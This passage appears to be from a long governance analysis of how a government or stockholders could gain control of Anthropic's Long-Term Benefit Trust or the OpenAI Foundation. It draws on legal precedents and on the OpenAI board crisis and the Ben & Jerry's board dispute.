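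The directors could also dilute the state's stake. If a government had 20% of Class A after Class F ended, Anthropic would have to issue a third more stock to other investors to reduce that stake to 15%. The threat alone might be useful in a negotiation. Issuing that much stock would be expensive and slow, and the government could ask a court to block an issue whose main purpose was to weaken its vote. A state that expected this could ask in advance for the right to buy its share of every new issue.

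A buyer might acquire a blocking stake before the trustees heard about it. Under the charter that the blogger read, Anthropic had to give them five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power. The blogger would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but admitted not knowing how much that would cost the company. At 2%, the trustees would probably have had time to object before the company sold a government its first large block.

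### Removing directors at OpenAI

OpenAI's stockholders have no override of this kind, but they can remove some of the company's directors by a two-thirds vote. Delaware's statement of no objection therefore describes the foundation's right to appoint directors as "sole", but not its right to remove them.

A holder needs more than a third of the votes to block a removal of this kind. A state that wanted a director removed would need about 65% of the other votes if it held 5% of the total, but only a third of them if it held half.

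The foundation's own stake may help it here, if its ordinary shares can vote. With about 22% of the stock, it would need allies holding about 11% more to protect a director. If a new law made the company issue enough stock to give a public fund half of the total, the foundation's stake would fall to about 11%. The fund could then remove a director with the support of holders of about 43% of the remaining stock, excluding the foundation's.

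Only the foundation can choose the replacement, but the state could remove one director after another until the foundation appointed someone the state found acceptable. A state with a majority of the votes might therefore get a partial veto over the board without any right to sit on it. The foundation could resist by appointing people the state disliked just as much, or perhaps by reappointing the director who had been removed. That contest would damage the company, and the foundation might give in first because its endowment is largely OpenAI stock.

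### Mergers, asset sales and changes to the rules

An 85% threshold protects little if a state can reach the same result through a decision, such as a merger, that needs only a bare majority of votes. Under Delaware's default rules, the board and a majority of the outstanding votes must approve a merger, and the merged company could have a new charter without a Class T share. Delaware courts also do not assume that a class with a vote on charter amendments has a vote on a merger with the same effect, so the drafters need to mention mergers explicitly.

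At present, a state could not push through a merger that the founders opposed. Anthropic told investors that its structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer (a public offer to buy shares directly from their owners) or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Even if every Class A holder accepted a government's offer, the Class T share would remain with the trust.

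Once Class F ended, a state with a majority of Class A could approve a merger at the stockholder stage and eventually elect three of the seven directors. It would then need the vote of one director elected by the trust for a board majority, and persuading one person could be far easier than winning 85% of the votes. The trustees' best defence would be to learn about the deal early and replace that director before the board voted, if the charter let them do so mid-term.

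Selling the company's assets could be even simpler. The board and a majority of the stockholders could sell Anthropic's models, data centres and contracts to a government-owned company. The trust would keep all its rights, but the company whose directors it elects would have no business left to run. OpenAI's agreement with California blocks this route more clearly by requiring the foundation's approval.

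Stockholders could also try to get round the trust more subtly, by amending the charter. For example, they could add two seats to a board of seven and fill both themselves, which would leave the trust's four directors in a minority. On a closer reading of the charter, Class T's own protections seemed to the blogger to prevent something similar. The blogger had at first thought the charter allowed it, because the clause on the board's composition lacked the special protection given to Class T. On the whole, the blogger thought these protections were consistent with a real attempt to make the trust independent, but wanted an expert in corporate law to check them.

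An amendment could also remove the public benefit from the charter and turn Anthropic into a traditional corporation. By default, this requires approval only from the board and a majority of the voting stock. The trust would still choose most of the directors, but those directors would have to put stockholders first. If a government were the largest stockholder, it would then have a much stronger legal claim on the board.

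Stockholders can usually change a company's bylaws, its more detailed internal rules, without the board's agreement. Delaware law lets bylaws require more than a simple majority of directors for a decision. If a state held enough Class A votes after the founders had gone, it might adopt a bylaw requiring five of the seven directors to approve any pause in training. The trust's four directors could then no longer order a pause alone. The charter could prevent this by protecting the board's ordinary voting rules or setting a high threshold for changing the bylaws.

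The Standard reports that Anthropic's prospectus provides for an end to its Class T stock, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That flexibility is sensible because it lets the company correct a mistake, but a powerful stockholder can try to use any such provision too.

### Taking the directors to court

A government that cannot win a vote can still sue over the directors' balancing duty, since even a tiny stake in Anthropic would meet the $2 million threshold for suing.

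The state could sue the directors whether they delayed a model or released it. It could claim that a delay neglected the stockholders' financial interests, or that a release neglected the public. Neither claim would be likely to succeed against informed and disinterested directors, and winning would not let the state appoint a director. The state would mainly gain delay, bad publicity for the board and, if the case got far enough, access to internal documents.

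The requirement that directors be disinterested might hurt the state more than it helped. A director who hoped for a government job, or whose company depended on government contracts, might lose the law's protection when voting on something the government wanted. Other stockholders could then ask a judge to review the decision closely, so the trustees would have a practical reason not to elect anyone with these ties.

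### Taking the trustees to court

Groups of large, long-term stockholders have a more direct legal power, which is the right to enforce the trust agreement. Enforcing the agreement means making the trustees follow it, so stockholders probably could not use this right to rewrite the trustees' duties. The blogger was less sure, and feared that it gave Anthropic or its stockholders a straightforward way to subvert the trust.

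But those duties are broad enough to be disputed. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees have to see to it that Anthropic, while making money, also serves its mission and stays committed to people whom its conduct materially affects. A government could accuse cautious trustees of neglecting profit, or of letting a rival country develop AI that would harm humanity. If a court agreed that the trustees had seriously breached their duties, it might order them to act differently or even remove them.

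The minimum holding period probably deters speculators, who want to buy shares, force a change and sell at a higher price, but it would do little to deter a state, which can wait for decades. Because the clause refers to groups, a government with too small a stake could join other long-term holders to reach the required percentage.

Anthropic can also enforce the agreement, and its board would normally decide whether to do so. The trustees are fairly safe from such a suit while the four directors they chose stay loyal to them. If one of the four sided with the three elected in the general vote, the company could sue the trustees.

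Other long-term stockholders could use the same clause against a government that had captured the trustees. They could ask a court to hold the trustees to their purpose without first assembling 85% of the votes. A state with 16% of the votes, enough to block an override, could not use them to block the lawsuit.

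## How trustees are chosen and dismissed

A government that cannot win an override or a lawsuit could still get what it wants if sympathetic people became trustees. Stockholders ordinarily have no vote on who becomes a trustee. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023, after a year of searching and interviewing, and the trustees have elected new trustees since then. Morley and colleagues compare this arrangement to a hospital whose directors choose one another.

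Anthropic keeps some influence over the choice of trustees, who select new members "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic (2026). Consultation does not give the company a veto, but trustees who need its cooperation are unlikely to elect someone its leaders strongly oppose.

### Nine trustees in three years

| From | Trustees in office | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson, Neil Buddy Shah | 5 |
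| December 2023 | Bahl, Christiano, Robinson, Shah | 4 |
| April 2024 | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | 3 |
| June 2025 | Bahl, Robinson, Shah, Richard Fontaine | 4 |
| January 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 3 |
| July 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Ben Bernanke | 4 |
| August 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke | 3 |
| October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs | 4 |

The trust fell to three members in August 2026, when Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Stubbs joined on 21 October, which apparently brought the trust back to four. Anthropic had said in July that it planned to add a fifth trustee, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By this count, all five seats have been full only during the trust's first three months.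 Shah, the chair, is the only founding trustee left.

### From AI safety towards public office

Christiano was the founding group's specialist in AI safety. Robinson ran an organisation in the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI catastrophes. Bahl and Shah led global development and health charities. Matheny brought national security experience, having directed the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

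The later appointees have much more experience in public office than the earlier ones, except for Stubbs, who is an experimental physicist. Fontaine has worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and on Capitol Hill, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Cuéllar served in three presidential administrations and on California's Supreme Court. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.

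In its October filing, Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the expertise it wanted in trustees. But its announcement of Bernanke's appointment described the four trustees' experience as covering "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics", which leaves out AI safety. Cuéllar probably came closest to having that expertise, because he had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, but he has since left.

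There is a good case for trustees like these. They choose directors who have to deal with governments, and someone who has worked at the National Security Council may be better at telling a routine request from an improper one. When Cuéllar joined, Shah argued that the trust needed people who understood AI's role in competition between nations. Bernanke's experience is unusually relevant because he chaired the Federal Reserve, which is designed to resist pressure from presidents, when the New York Fed created the AIG trust.

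The same careers can make trustees easier for a government to influence. Former officials have friends in the departments they worked for, and some hope to go back. They may also share a government's assumptions. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, Dario Amodei said that democratic nations needed to maintain leadership in responsible AI. A trustee who agreed might find it hard to refuse an administration that wanted faster development to stay ahead of China, even if nobody had offered them anything.

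These trustees have worked for presidents of both parties, which makes it less likely that one administration could count on all of them. The directors they elect include Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard. Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei's praise for his career in "technology, public service, and governance". His contacts might help the company resist an unreasonable demand, or they might make him more willing to accept one.

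Cuéllar had been a trustee for about seven months when Anthropic made him its first head of global affairs. Business Today's *Anthropic appoints Mariano Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief* reports that the company expects him to work with the Trump administration. Anthropic pays trustees only for their time and service, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company still has a reason to please its managers. A government with influence over those managers would then have some influence over the trustee.

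### How trustees leave

Trustees serve one-year terms, so those who want to replace a colleague can decline to re-elect them when the term ends, without alleging misconduct. Delaware trust law also allows the Court of Chancery to remove a trustee for a breach of trust or for being unfit to serve. A fellow trustee can request this but would need evidence.

Trustees have often left because of other work. Matheny stepped down to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he runs. Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. There is no sign that the government hired him to weaken the trust, but a government that wanted vacancies could create them by offering trustees attractive public jobs, and few people would call that interference.

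The remaining trustees can leave a seat empty for a long time. Fourteen months passed between Christiano's departure and Fontaine's arrival. Waiting for a good candidate is sensible, but it gives each remaining trustee more power until the seat is filled.

### How many friendly trustees make a majority

If the trust decides by a majority of the trustees in office, a state needs three friendly trustees to control it when all five seats are filled. When only three are filled, the state needs two, who can then elect two more friendly trustees to the empty seats and give it four votes out of five.

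Vacancies help the state in this way only if its allies replace trustees who leave. If three independent trustees stay and the state's allies fill the two empty seats, the allies have two of the five votes and need one more.

The trust seems to have four trustees now, so two friendly trustees can produce a tie, which could be enough to take control. If an independent trustee's term ended first, the two friendly trustees could refuse to re-elect that person and would then have two of the three remaining votes. The independent trustees could do the same if a friendly trustee's term ended first. The order in which terms end could therefore decide who controls the trust, unless its rules let trustees stay until they have successors.

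A state would struggle most to get its first supporter elected, because the existing trustees elect every new trustee and the state would have to persuade or mislead people it doesn't control. This protects against state control much better than the short terms suggest. But once the state's supporters hold a majority, they can keep electing one another under the same rule.

### How long a takeover would take

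The length of trustees' terms affects how quickly a state could gain control of a majority of seats. In the worst case, the state can choose the replacement whenever a term ends. If a body has n seats and terms of L years that end at even intervals, a seat opens every L/n years. The state would then need between (m − 1)L/n and mL/n years to fill the m seats needed for a majority, depending on how soon the first term ends.

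| Body | Seats needed | Time needed if nobody leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| Five trustees, one-year terms ending together | 3 | Up to 1 year |
| Five trustees, one-year terms ending at intervals | 3 | About 5 to 7 months |
| Five trustees, five-year terms ending at intervals | 3 | 2 to 3 years |
| Five trustees, ten-year terms ending at intervals | 3 | 4 to 6 years |
| Federal Reserve Board, seven governors with fourteen-year terms | 4 | 6 to 8 years |

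Staggering one-year terms does little, because they all end within a year. Five-year terms would still let a president replace a majority of trustees within one four-year presidential term. Ten-year terms would make that barely possible.

Long terms work only if trustees serve them out. Four of Anthropic's five founding trustees left within about 28 months, and two of the current four joined between July and October 2026. If two of five trustees with ten-year terms resigned at once, a state that chose their successors would need only one more seat for a majority. That seat could open within two years, or take up to six if the two seats the state had just filled were the next to expire. Long terms would also make it slower to replace trustees whom a state had already captured.

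Control of the trust would not immediately give the state control of the company, because the new trustees would still have to replace directors.

### Replacing the foundation's directors

The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders to elect its board, so its directors also choose their successors. A majority can dismiss a director too, as the nonprofit's board did with Altman in November 2023. A government would need six of the eleven directors on its side, twice as many as at a full Anthropic trust. But most of the eleven also sit on the company's board, so winning them over would give the government influence over both the foundation and the company.

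The foundation's board has also been growing. New seats can change the balance without anyone being removed, but only if the existing directors agree. Six friendly directors could elect more allies and make a narrow majority secure.

State officials have already influenced who joins the foundation's board without a right to appoint anyone. Christiano's appointment met a condition set by the attorneys general, but any suitable person could have met it. If a government insisted on a particular person, it would be much closer to choosing the director itself.

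### When a company becomes part of the government

A law could avoid this persuasion by letting the president appoint the trustees, as Senator Sanders's bill would do for the commission that votes the public's shares. Such appointments might make the company part of the government.

The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, an artist, wanted to put a political display on a billboard in New York's Penn Station, but Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restrains the government but not private companies. Amtrak pointed out that Congress had specified, in the law creating the railway, that it was not a government agency.

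The Supreme Court held that this label did not settle the matter. A corporation is part of the government for the purposes of constitutional rights if the government:

- creates it by a special law;
- does so to further governmental objectives; and
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all three conditions, and the president appointed six of its nine directors. The Court distinguished it from Conrail, a freight railway that the government was meant to control only while it held a large share of the railway's debt. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington likewise found that Fannie Mae, a mortgage company in government conservatorship, had not become part of the government, because the government's control was not permanent.

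Private founders incorporated Anthropic and OpenAI under Delaware's general law, so a government stake, however large, would probably not make either company part of the government for constitutional purposes, as Amtrak is. A national AI developer that Congress created for public purposes would be different. If the president had permanent power to appoint trustees who elected most of its directors, a court might well treat that indirect power as government control of the board.

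The developer would then have to respect constitutional rights. A user could challenge its rules on political content much as Lebron challenged Amtrak's billboard policy. That would give the public some protection against a state-controlled AI but would not protect the trustees from the president who appointed them.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress used to protect many officials by allowing presidents to dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In 1935 the Supreme Court, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump dismissed an FTC member, Rebecca Slaughter, and she sued. A district court relied on the 1935 precedent to rule for her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but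 not Fed director*.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* and holding that the president must be able to dismiss FTC commissioners at will. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president. The Court found that the FTC exercises executive power by making binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court.

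The Court did not fully define executive power, but said that an agency exercises it when it "executes" Congress's instructions against private parties. Sanders's commission might well fit this description, since it would use votes Congress had given it to block companies' decisions. If it does, a president could dismiss the commissioners before their terms ended, even if the law said otherwise. The staggered terms in the table above would then offer almost no protection.

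Trustees who only elected directors would have a better argument for protection from dismissal, because they would not regulate anyone. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). But his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the Federal Reserve governors' protection because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI body would lack. The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies concerned with monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

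Letting a cabinet secretary appoint the trustees might not help either. The Court left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials appointed by department heads. Under an older default rule, whoever appoints an official can also remove that official unless a statute provides otherwise. A law that let the government appoint trustees but did not mention dismissal could therefore give it both powers.

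Judges are still working out the limits of the Slaughter ruling. On 17 November 2026, an appeals court panel considered the Trump administration's attempt to remove members of two little-known boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

Some protections have held up in court. In November 2026 the same appeals court ruled that officials had unlawfully tried to fire the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster. The law required approval from an advisory board, and Trump had made that approval impossible to get by dismissing six of the board's seven members. TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director* reports that the judges unanimously rejected the argument that the approval requirement was unconstitutional.

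### The US Institute of Peace

Congress founded the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit to help prevent and resolve conflicts abroad. The president appoints most of its board with the Senate's consent, while the secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University have seats because of their jobs. By law, the US president can remove appointed members only on limited grounds or if enough board members or the relevant congressional committees recommend it.

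On 14 March 2025 the White House dismissed the board's other voting members. The three officials who remained replaced the institute's president, and on 17 March members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, entered its headquarters with police help. The administration won a majority without having to appoint anyone, because it removed everyone except its own officials.

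Former board members sued. On 19 May Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and that the actions that followed from them were void. She found that the institute did not exercise executive power. On 27 June an appeals court panel suspended her ruling. The panel thought the government was likely to win because the institute's work abroad exercised the president's power over foreign affairs. The institute makes no rules that bind private companies, so its case suggests that trustees of a government-appointed AI trust might not be safe from dismissal even if the trust did not regulate.

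The fight continued into autumn 2026, when the appeals court temporarily barred Trump from putting his name on the building, according to The New Republic's *Trump Denied Another Chance to Carve Name Into Something*. By then the administration had controlled the institute for most of the time since March 2025.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. Its founding law called it a private nonprofit and not "an agency or establishment of the United States Government", the same words Congress used for Amtrak. The law also barred federal officials from directing or controlling the corporation, but the president appointed its directors with the Senate's consent.

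On 28 April 2025 the White House sent emails dismissing three of the corporation's five serving directors. Four of the board's nine seats were already empty, so the dismissals would have left two directors. The corporation and the three directors sued the next day.

On 8 June Judge Randolph Moss refused to order an immediate halt to the dismissals. He found that the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to win or would suffer irreparable harm. The three directors stayed on anyway. The corporation argued that, as a District of Columbia nonprofit, it could set its own rules for removing directors. In July the Justice Department sued to force the three out.

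Congress made the argument largely irrelevant later that month by cancelling about $1.1 billion of the corporation's future funding. The corporation announced in August that it would wind down, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. Its directors had resisted dismissal for longer than those of the Institute of Peace, but the corporation had no other source of money on a similar scale.

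### What a private trust changes

The president appointed most of the directors at both organisations, so he could at least claim a power to dismiss them. He has no such claim over Anthropic's trustees. An email from the White House dismissing Shah or Bernanke would have no legal effect. A government that wanted a trustee removed would have to persuade the other trustees or help someone make a case in court.

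No trustee holds a seat on the trust because of a government job. If several trustees resigned under pressure, those left would still be private trustees, whereas the dismissals at the Institute of Peace left only officials on its board. If two groups each claimed to be Anthropic's rightful directors, Delaware law has a fast court procedure to decide between them. But even a fast case takes time, and the administration dismantled much of the Institute of Peace in the two months before Howell ruled.

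A drawback of private selection is that outsiders can't tell whether a government suggested a trustee or objected to one, because Anthropic announces its trustees after they have been elected. Presidential nominees, by contrast, usually face questions in the Senate, and the public can see who chose them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock market listing to put more pressure on the structure. A listing also gives many more people a financial interest in who the trustees are.

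A publicly owned developer might compromise by letting the government appoint two of five trustees and leaving the other three to choose their own successors. Since two is not a majority, the developer would be less likely to count as part of the government under *Lebron*. But the president might be able to dismiss the government's two trustees at will, which would encourage them to vote together. If one of the other seats fell vacant, they could block a replacement by tying the vote two to two, and if a second fell vacant, they would be a majority of the remaining trustees.

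## What happened when such bodies met resistance

The rules for choosing and dismissing trustees matter less if opponents can force trustees out some other way, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole business, and no investor could vote them out. Yet five days after four of them dismissed Sam Altman, three of those four had agreed to leave the board.

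OpenAI's business was then a limited liability company run by the nonprofit's directors, and Microsoft owned 49% of it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a warning OpenAI gave every investor, which advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said the company's mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. On paper, the directors had very broad discretion.

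### Five days at OpenAI

Four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive and as a director on a video call at noon on 17 November. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The chair, Greg Brockman, was not on the call and resigned in protest. The board accused Altman in a statement of not being "consistently candid" with it. Journalists reported that some directors thought he was commercialising products too fast, and that he had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Concern about safety was probably one of several reasons for the dismissal.

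Microsoft learned of the decision moments before the announcement. It publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. The directors held out for two days, and on 19 November they named an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive.

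Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it with colleagues to lead a new AI research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed it, as did Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier. On 22 November the board gave in. D'Angelo stayed, two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

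Private lobbying had failed for two days before the job offer and the staff letter, which suggests that the offer and the letter changed the outcome. Without Microsoft's offer, 700 people would have had to look for work separately, and without the staff, Microsoft would have gained little more than two executives. Together they removed the board's reason to hold out. A director might accept the collapse of a company that seemed dangerous, but the researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no power over them.

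The employees had their own interests. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note that calls staff with equity "superstakeholders", on the theory that they will care more about profit than about a social mission. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but did not tell the staff about any particular danger. A fuller explanation might have kept some of the 700 on their side.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

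A year later, in December 2024, OpenAI's own management challenged the nonprofit's control. Management proposed a plan that would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake and no control, and it promised "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". One reason was that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the existing company, which capped investors' profits, with one that did not.

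In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It told employees it had made the decision after talking to "civic leaders" and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI still removed the profit cap, as SoftBank had asked.

In 2025 a threat to withhold money was not enough to make the nonprofit give up control, because according to Fried and Reiter it could not do so without the attorneys general's approval. The directors had been able to end the 2023 crisis by giving in, but now they would have needed the consent of officials who did not work for OpenAI, owned none of it and could not move to Microsoft. This is the clearest success for trustee control in any of these disputes, and it depended more on outside supervision than on any resolve of the nonprofit's board.

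Investors gained the power to remove some of OpenAI Group's directors by a two-thirds vote. According to Fried and Reiter's reading of the company's charter, the foundation's shares do not count in such a vote, so they cannot protect a director. But investors can remove at most a third of the board in any 12-month period, and Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite".

The reversal may not be final. Fried told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Fried and Reiter doubt that the present directors will soon attempt anything like the events of 2023. They suppose that OpenAI chose people who would behave differently, and point out that rivals have caught up, so slowing one company would do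 the public less good.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's had a board of this kind for 25 years. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an eleven-member board and would appoint only two of the members. The other nine were independent directors who elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one of them removed.

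These directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of its brand. They controlled charitable giving and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of the board reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled everything else, including finance, operations and the choice of chief executive. The staff who ran the website and signed the contracts therefore reported to someone Unilever had appointed.

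For two decades Unilever and the directors settled their disputes in private, and the directors sometimes prevailed. The directors say Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected.

Peace between the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever ended in July 2021. The board, then chaired by Anuradha Mittal, objected to sales in the West Bank and decided not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever opposed the decision. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the public announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel through a different arrangement.

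In June 2022 Unilever kept that promise by settling Zinger's lawsuit and giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely, including the Hebrew brand names and the right to register Arabic ones. The board sued on 5 July, after the deal had closed, and later alleged that Unilever had also stopped paying the independent directors.

In a settlement with the board that December, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, though it could refuse a choice on reasonable grounds. It refused her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. When it refused her next choices, the board sued again, in November 2024. The following June, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a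 year. Unilever said the foundation's trustees resisted basic oversight.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independents resigned rather than sign, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the other independent directors.

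The former directors asked to amend their lawsuit to challenge the new bylaws, but litigation has gone poorly for them. A federal judge dismissed major portions of a Ben & Jerry's suit against Unilever on 21 August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Cohen told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the dispute was about "whether it will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

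Magnum gives a different reason for wanting Mittal gone, accusing her of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Whether or not the accusation is true, term limits and codes of conduct are ordinary features of good governance, but an owner who can impose them on sitting directors can use them to remove an entire board.

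### Too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter describe the people on these boards as "self-appointed mission guardians". Critics usually say that such guardians do too little because they give in over time to the company's need for money. Fried and Reiter add that they may also do too much, because investors cannot replace them and a company cannot easily reward people for achieving a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity.

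Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians at both companies caused "double trouble" by harming or endangering investors while achieving the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Zinger went from licensee to owner. Altman kept his job, while Sutskever and Murati, whom the press regarded as among OpenAI's more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's arrangement, which lets stockholders override the trustees. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect fear of it to stop trustees from going too far.

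They sensibly exclude foundation-controlled companies such as Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies need profits to pay for a school or for medical research and so have little reason to fight investors. But this leaves a sample of only three companies. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The evidence of harm is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value over a short period in July 2021, but it published disappointing results at about the same time. OpenAI's investors came close to ruin in 2023, but by March 2026 the company was worth $852 billion. The harm to OpenAI's mission is also unclear, because Altman would have stayed in charge if the directors had done nothing. When they failed, they lost their seats, and the company perhaps lost some researchers, who might have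 left anyway.

A bigger problem is that "fully insulated", as Fried and Reiter use it, means only that investors have no vote to remove the guardians. Fried told Gioino that the Ben & Jerry's directors "could do whatever they wanted", but they couldn't stop the sales in Israel, edit their own company's announcement or, by their account, make sure that Unilever paid them. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames an unchecked parent company for the trouble. That explanation fits at least as well, since the directors had enough power to start the dispute but not to win it.

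OpenAI's directors had far more formal power and lost much faster. Neither case shows whether an investor override would have helped, because opponents removed the guardians without one. An override might have made the guardians more careful beforehand, but it might also have let investors remove them before outsiders knew of the dispute.

Anthropic's listing has since changed the arrangement that Fried and Reiter praised in May 2026. Wall Street probably can't veto the mission by itself, despite the headline on Gioino's article. If thezvi is right about who can now use the override, the founders and employees are the greatest threat to Anthropic's trustees. There is a precedent, since OpenAI's staff defeated its board.

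### Anthropic's trust in office

No serious clash between the trust and Anthropic is publicly known. The record so far consists mainly of appointments, and the trust acquired its rights faster than it used them. According to Fried and Reiter, the charter entitled the trust to a second seat in May 2026 or when Anthropic had raised $5 billion, and to a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion, whichever came sooner. Anthropic raised the money early, so the trust was entitled to its third seat by November 2024, two and a half years before the May 2027 date.

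Anthropic's trust was due to make its first appointment in autumn 2023, but AI Lab Watch later complained that the company had not said whether this had happened. In 2026 the trust's four seats seem to have been full only briefly, and outsiders disagree about which directors it chose. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei among the trust's directors in April 2026 and Chris Liddell among those of the common stockholders, while loops lists them the other way round.

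Trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. If so, they used their right to advise, but there is no sign that they had to overcome objections.

The lack of a public crisis at Anthropic is hard to interpret. Fried and Reiter list several possible reasons for it, including the company's youth and the particular people in charge, but say they don't know which is right. AI Lab Watch argued in an early post that stockholders could weaken Anthropic's trust without using their override, because trustees who expected to lose their powers would avoid displeasing anyone who could take those powers away. It asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let an auditor describe it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic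 IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted summary of Canadian television reporting.

Anthropic presents some of the trust's limits as deliberate. Two weeks after OpenAI's crisis, a spokesperson stressed that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* that stability was key: "They don't want their company to fall apart." But she still thought the Altman affair could be repeated.

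Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission, even if this hurts near-term stockholder value, according to NDTV Profit. thezvi thinks the company downplays how far it would go, and notes that under the prospectus it will not attempt an industry-wide slowdown alone.

If Anthropic's trustees decided to remove Dario Amodei, they could freely replace only three directors, one short of a majority. Head Topics reports that removing the seventh director also requires the consent of the nominating committee, which it expects the founders to control. If that director backed Amodei, the trustees could not remove him without the committee's consent.

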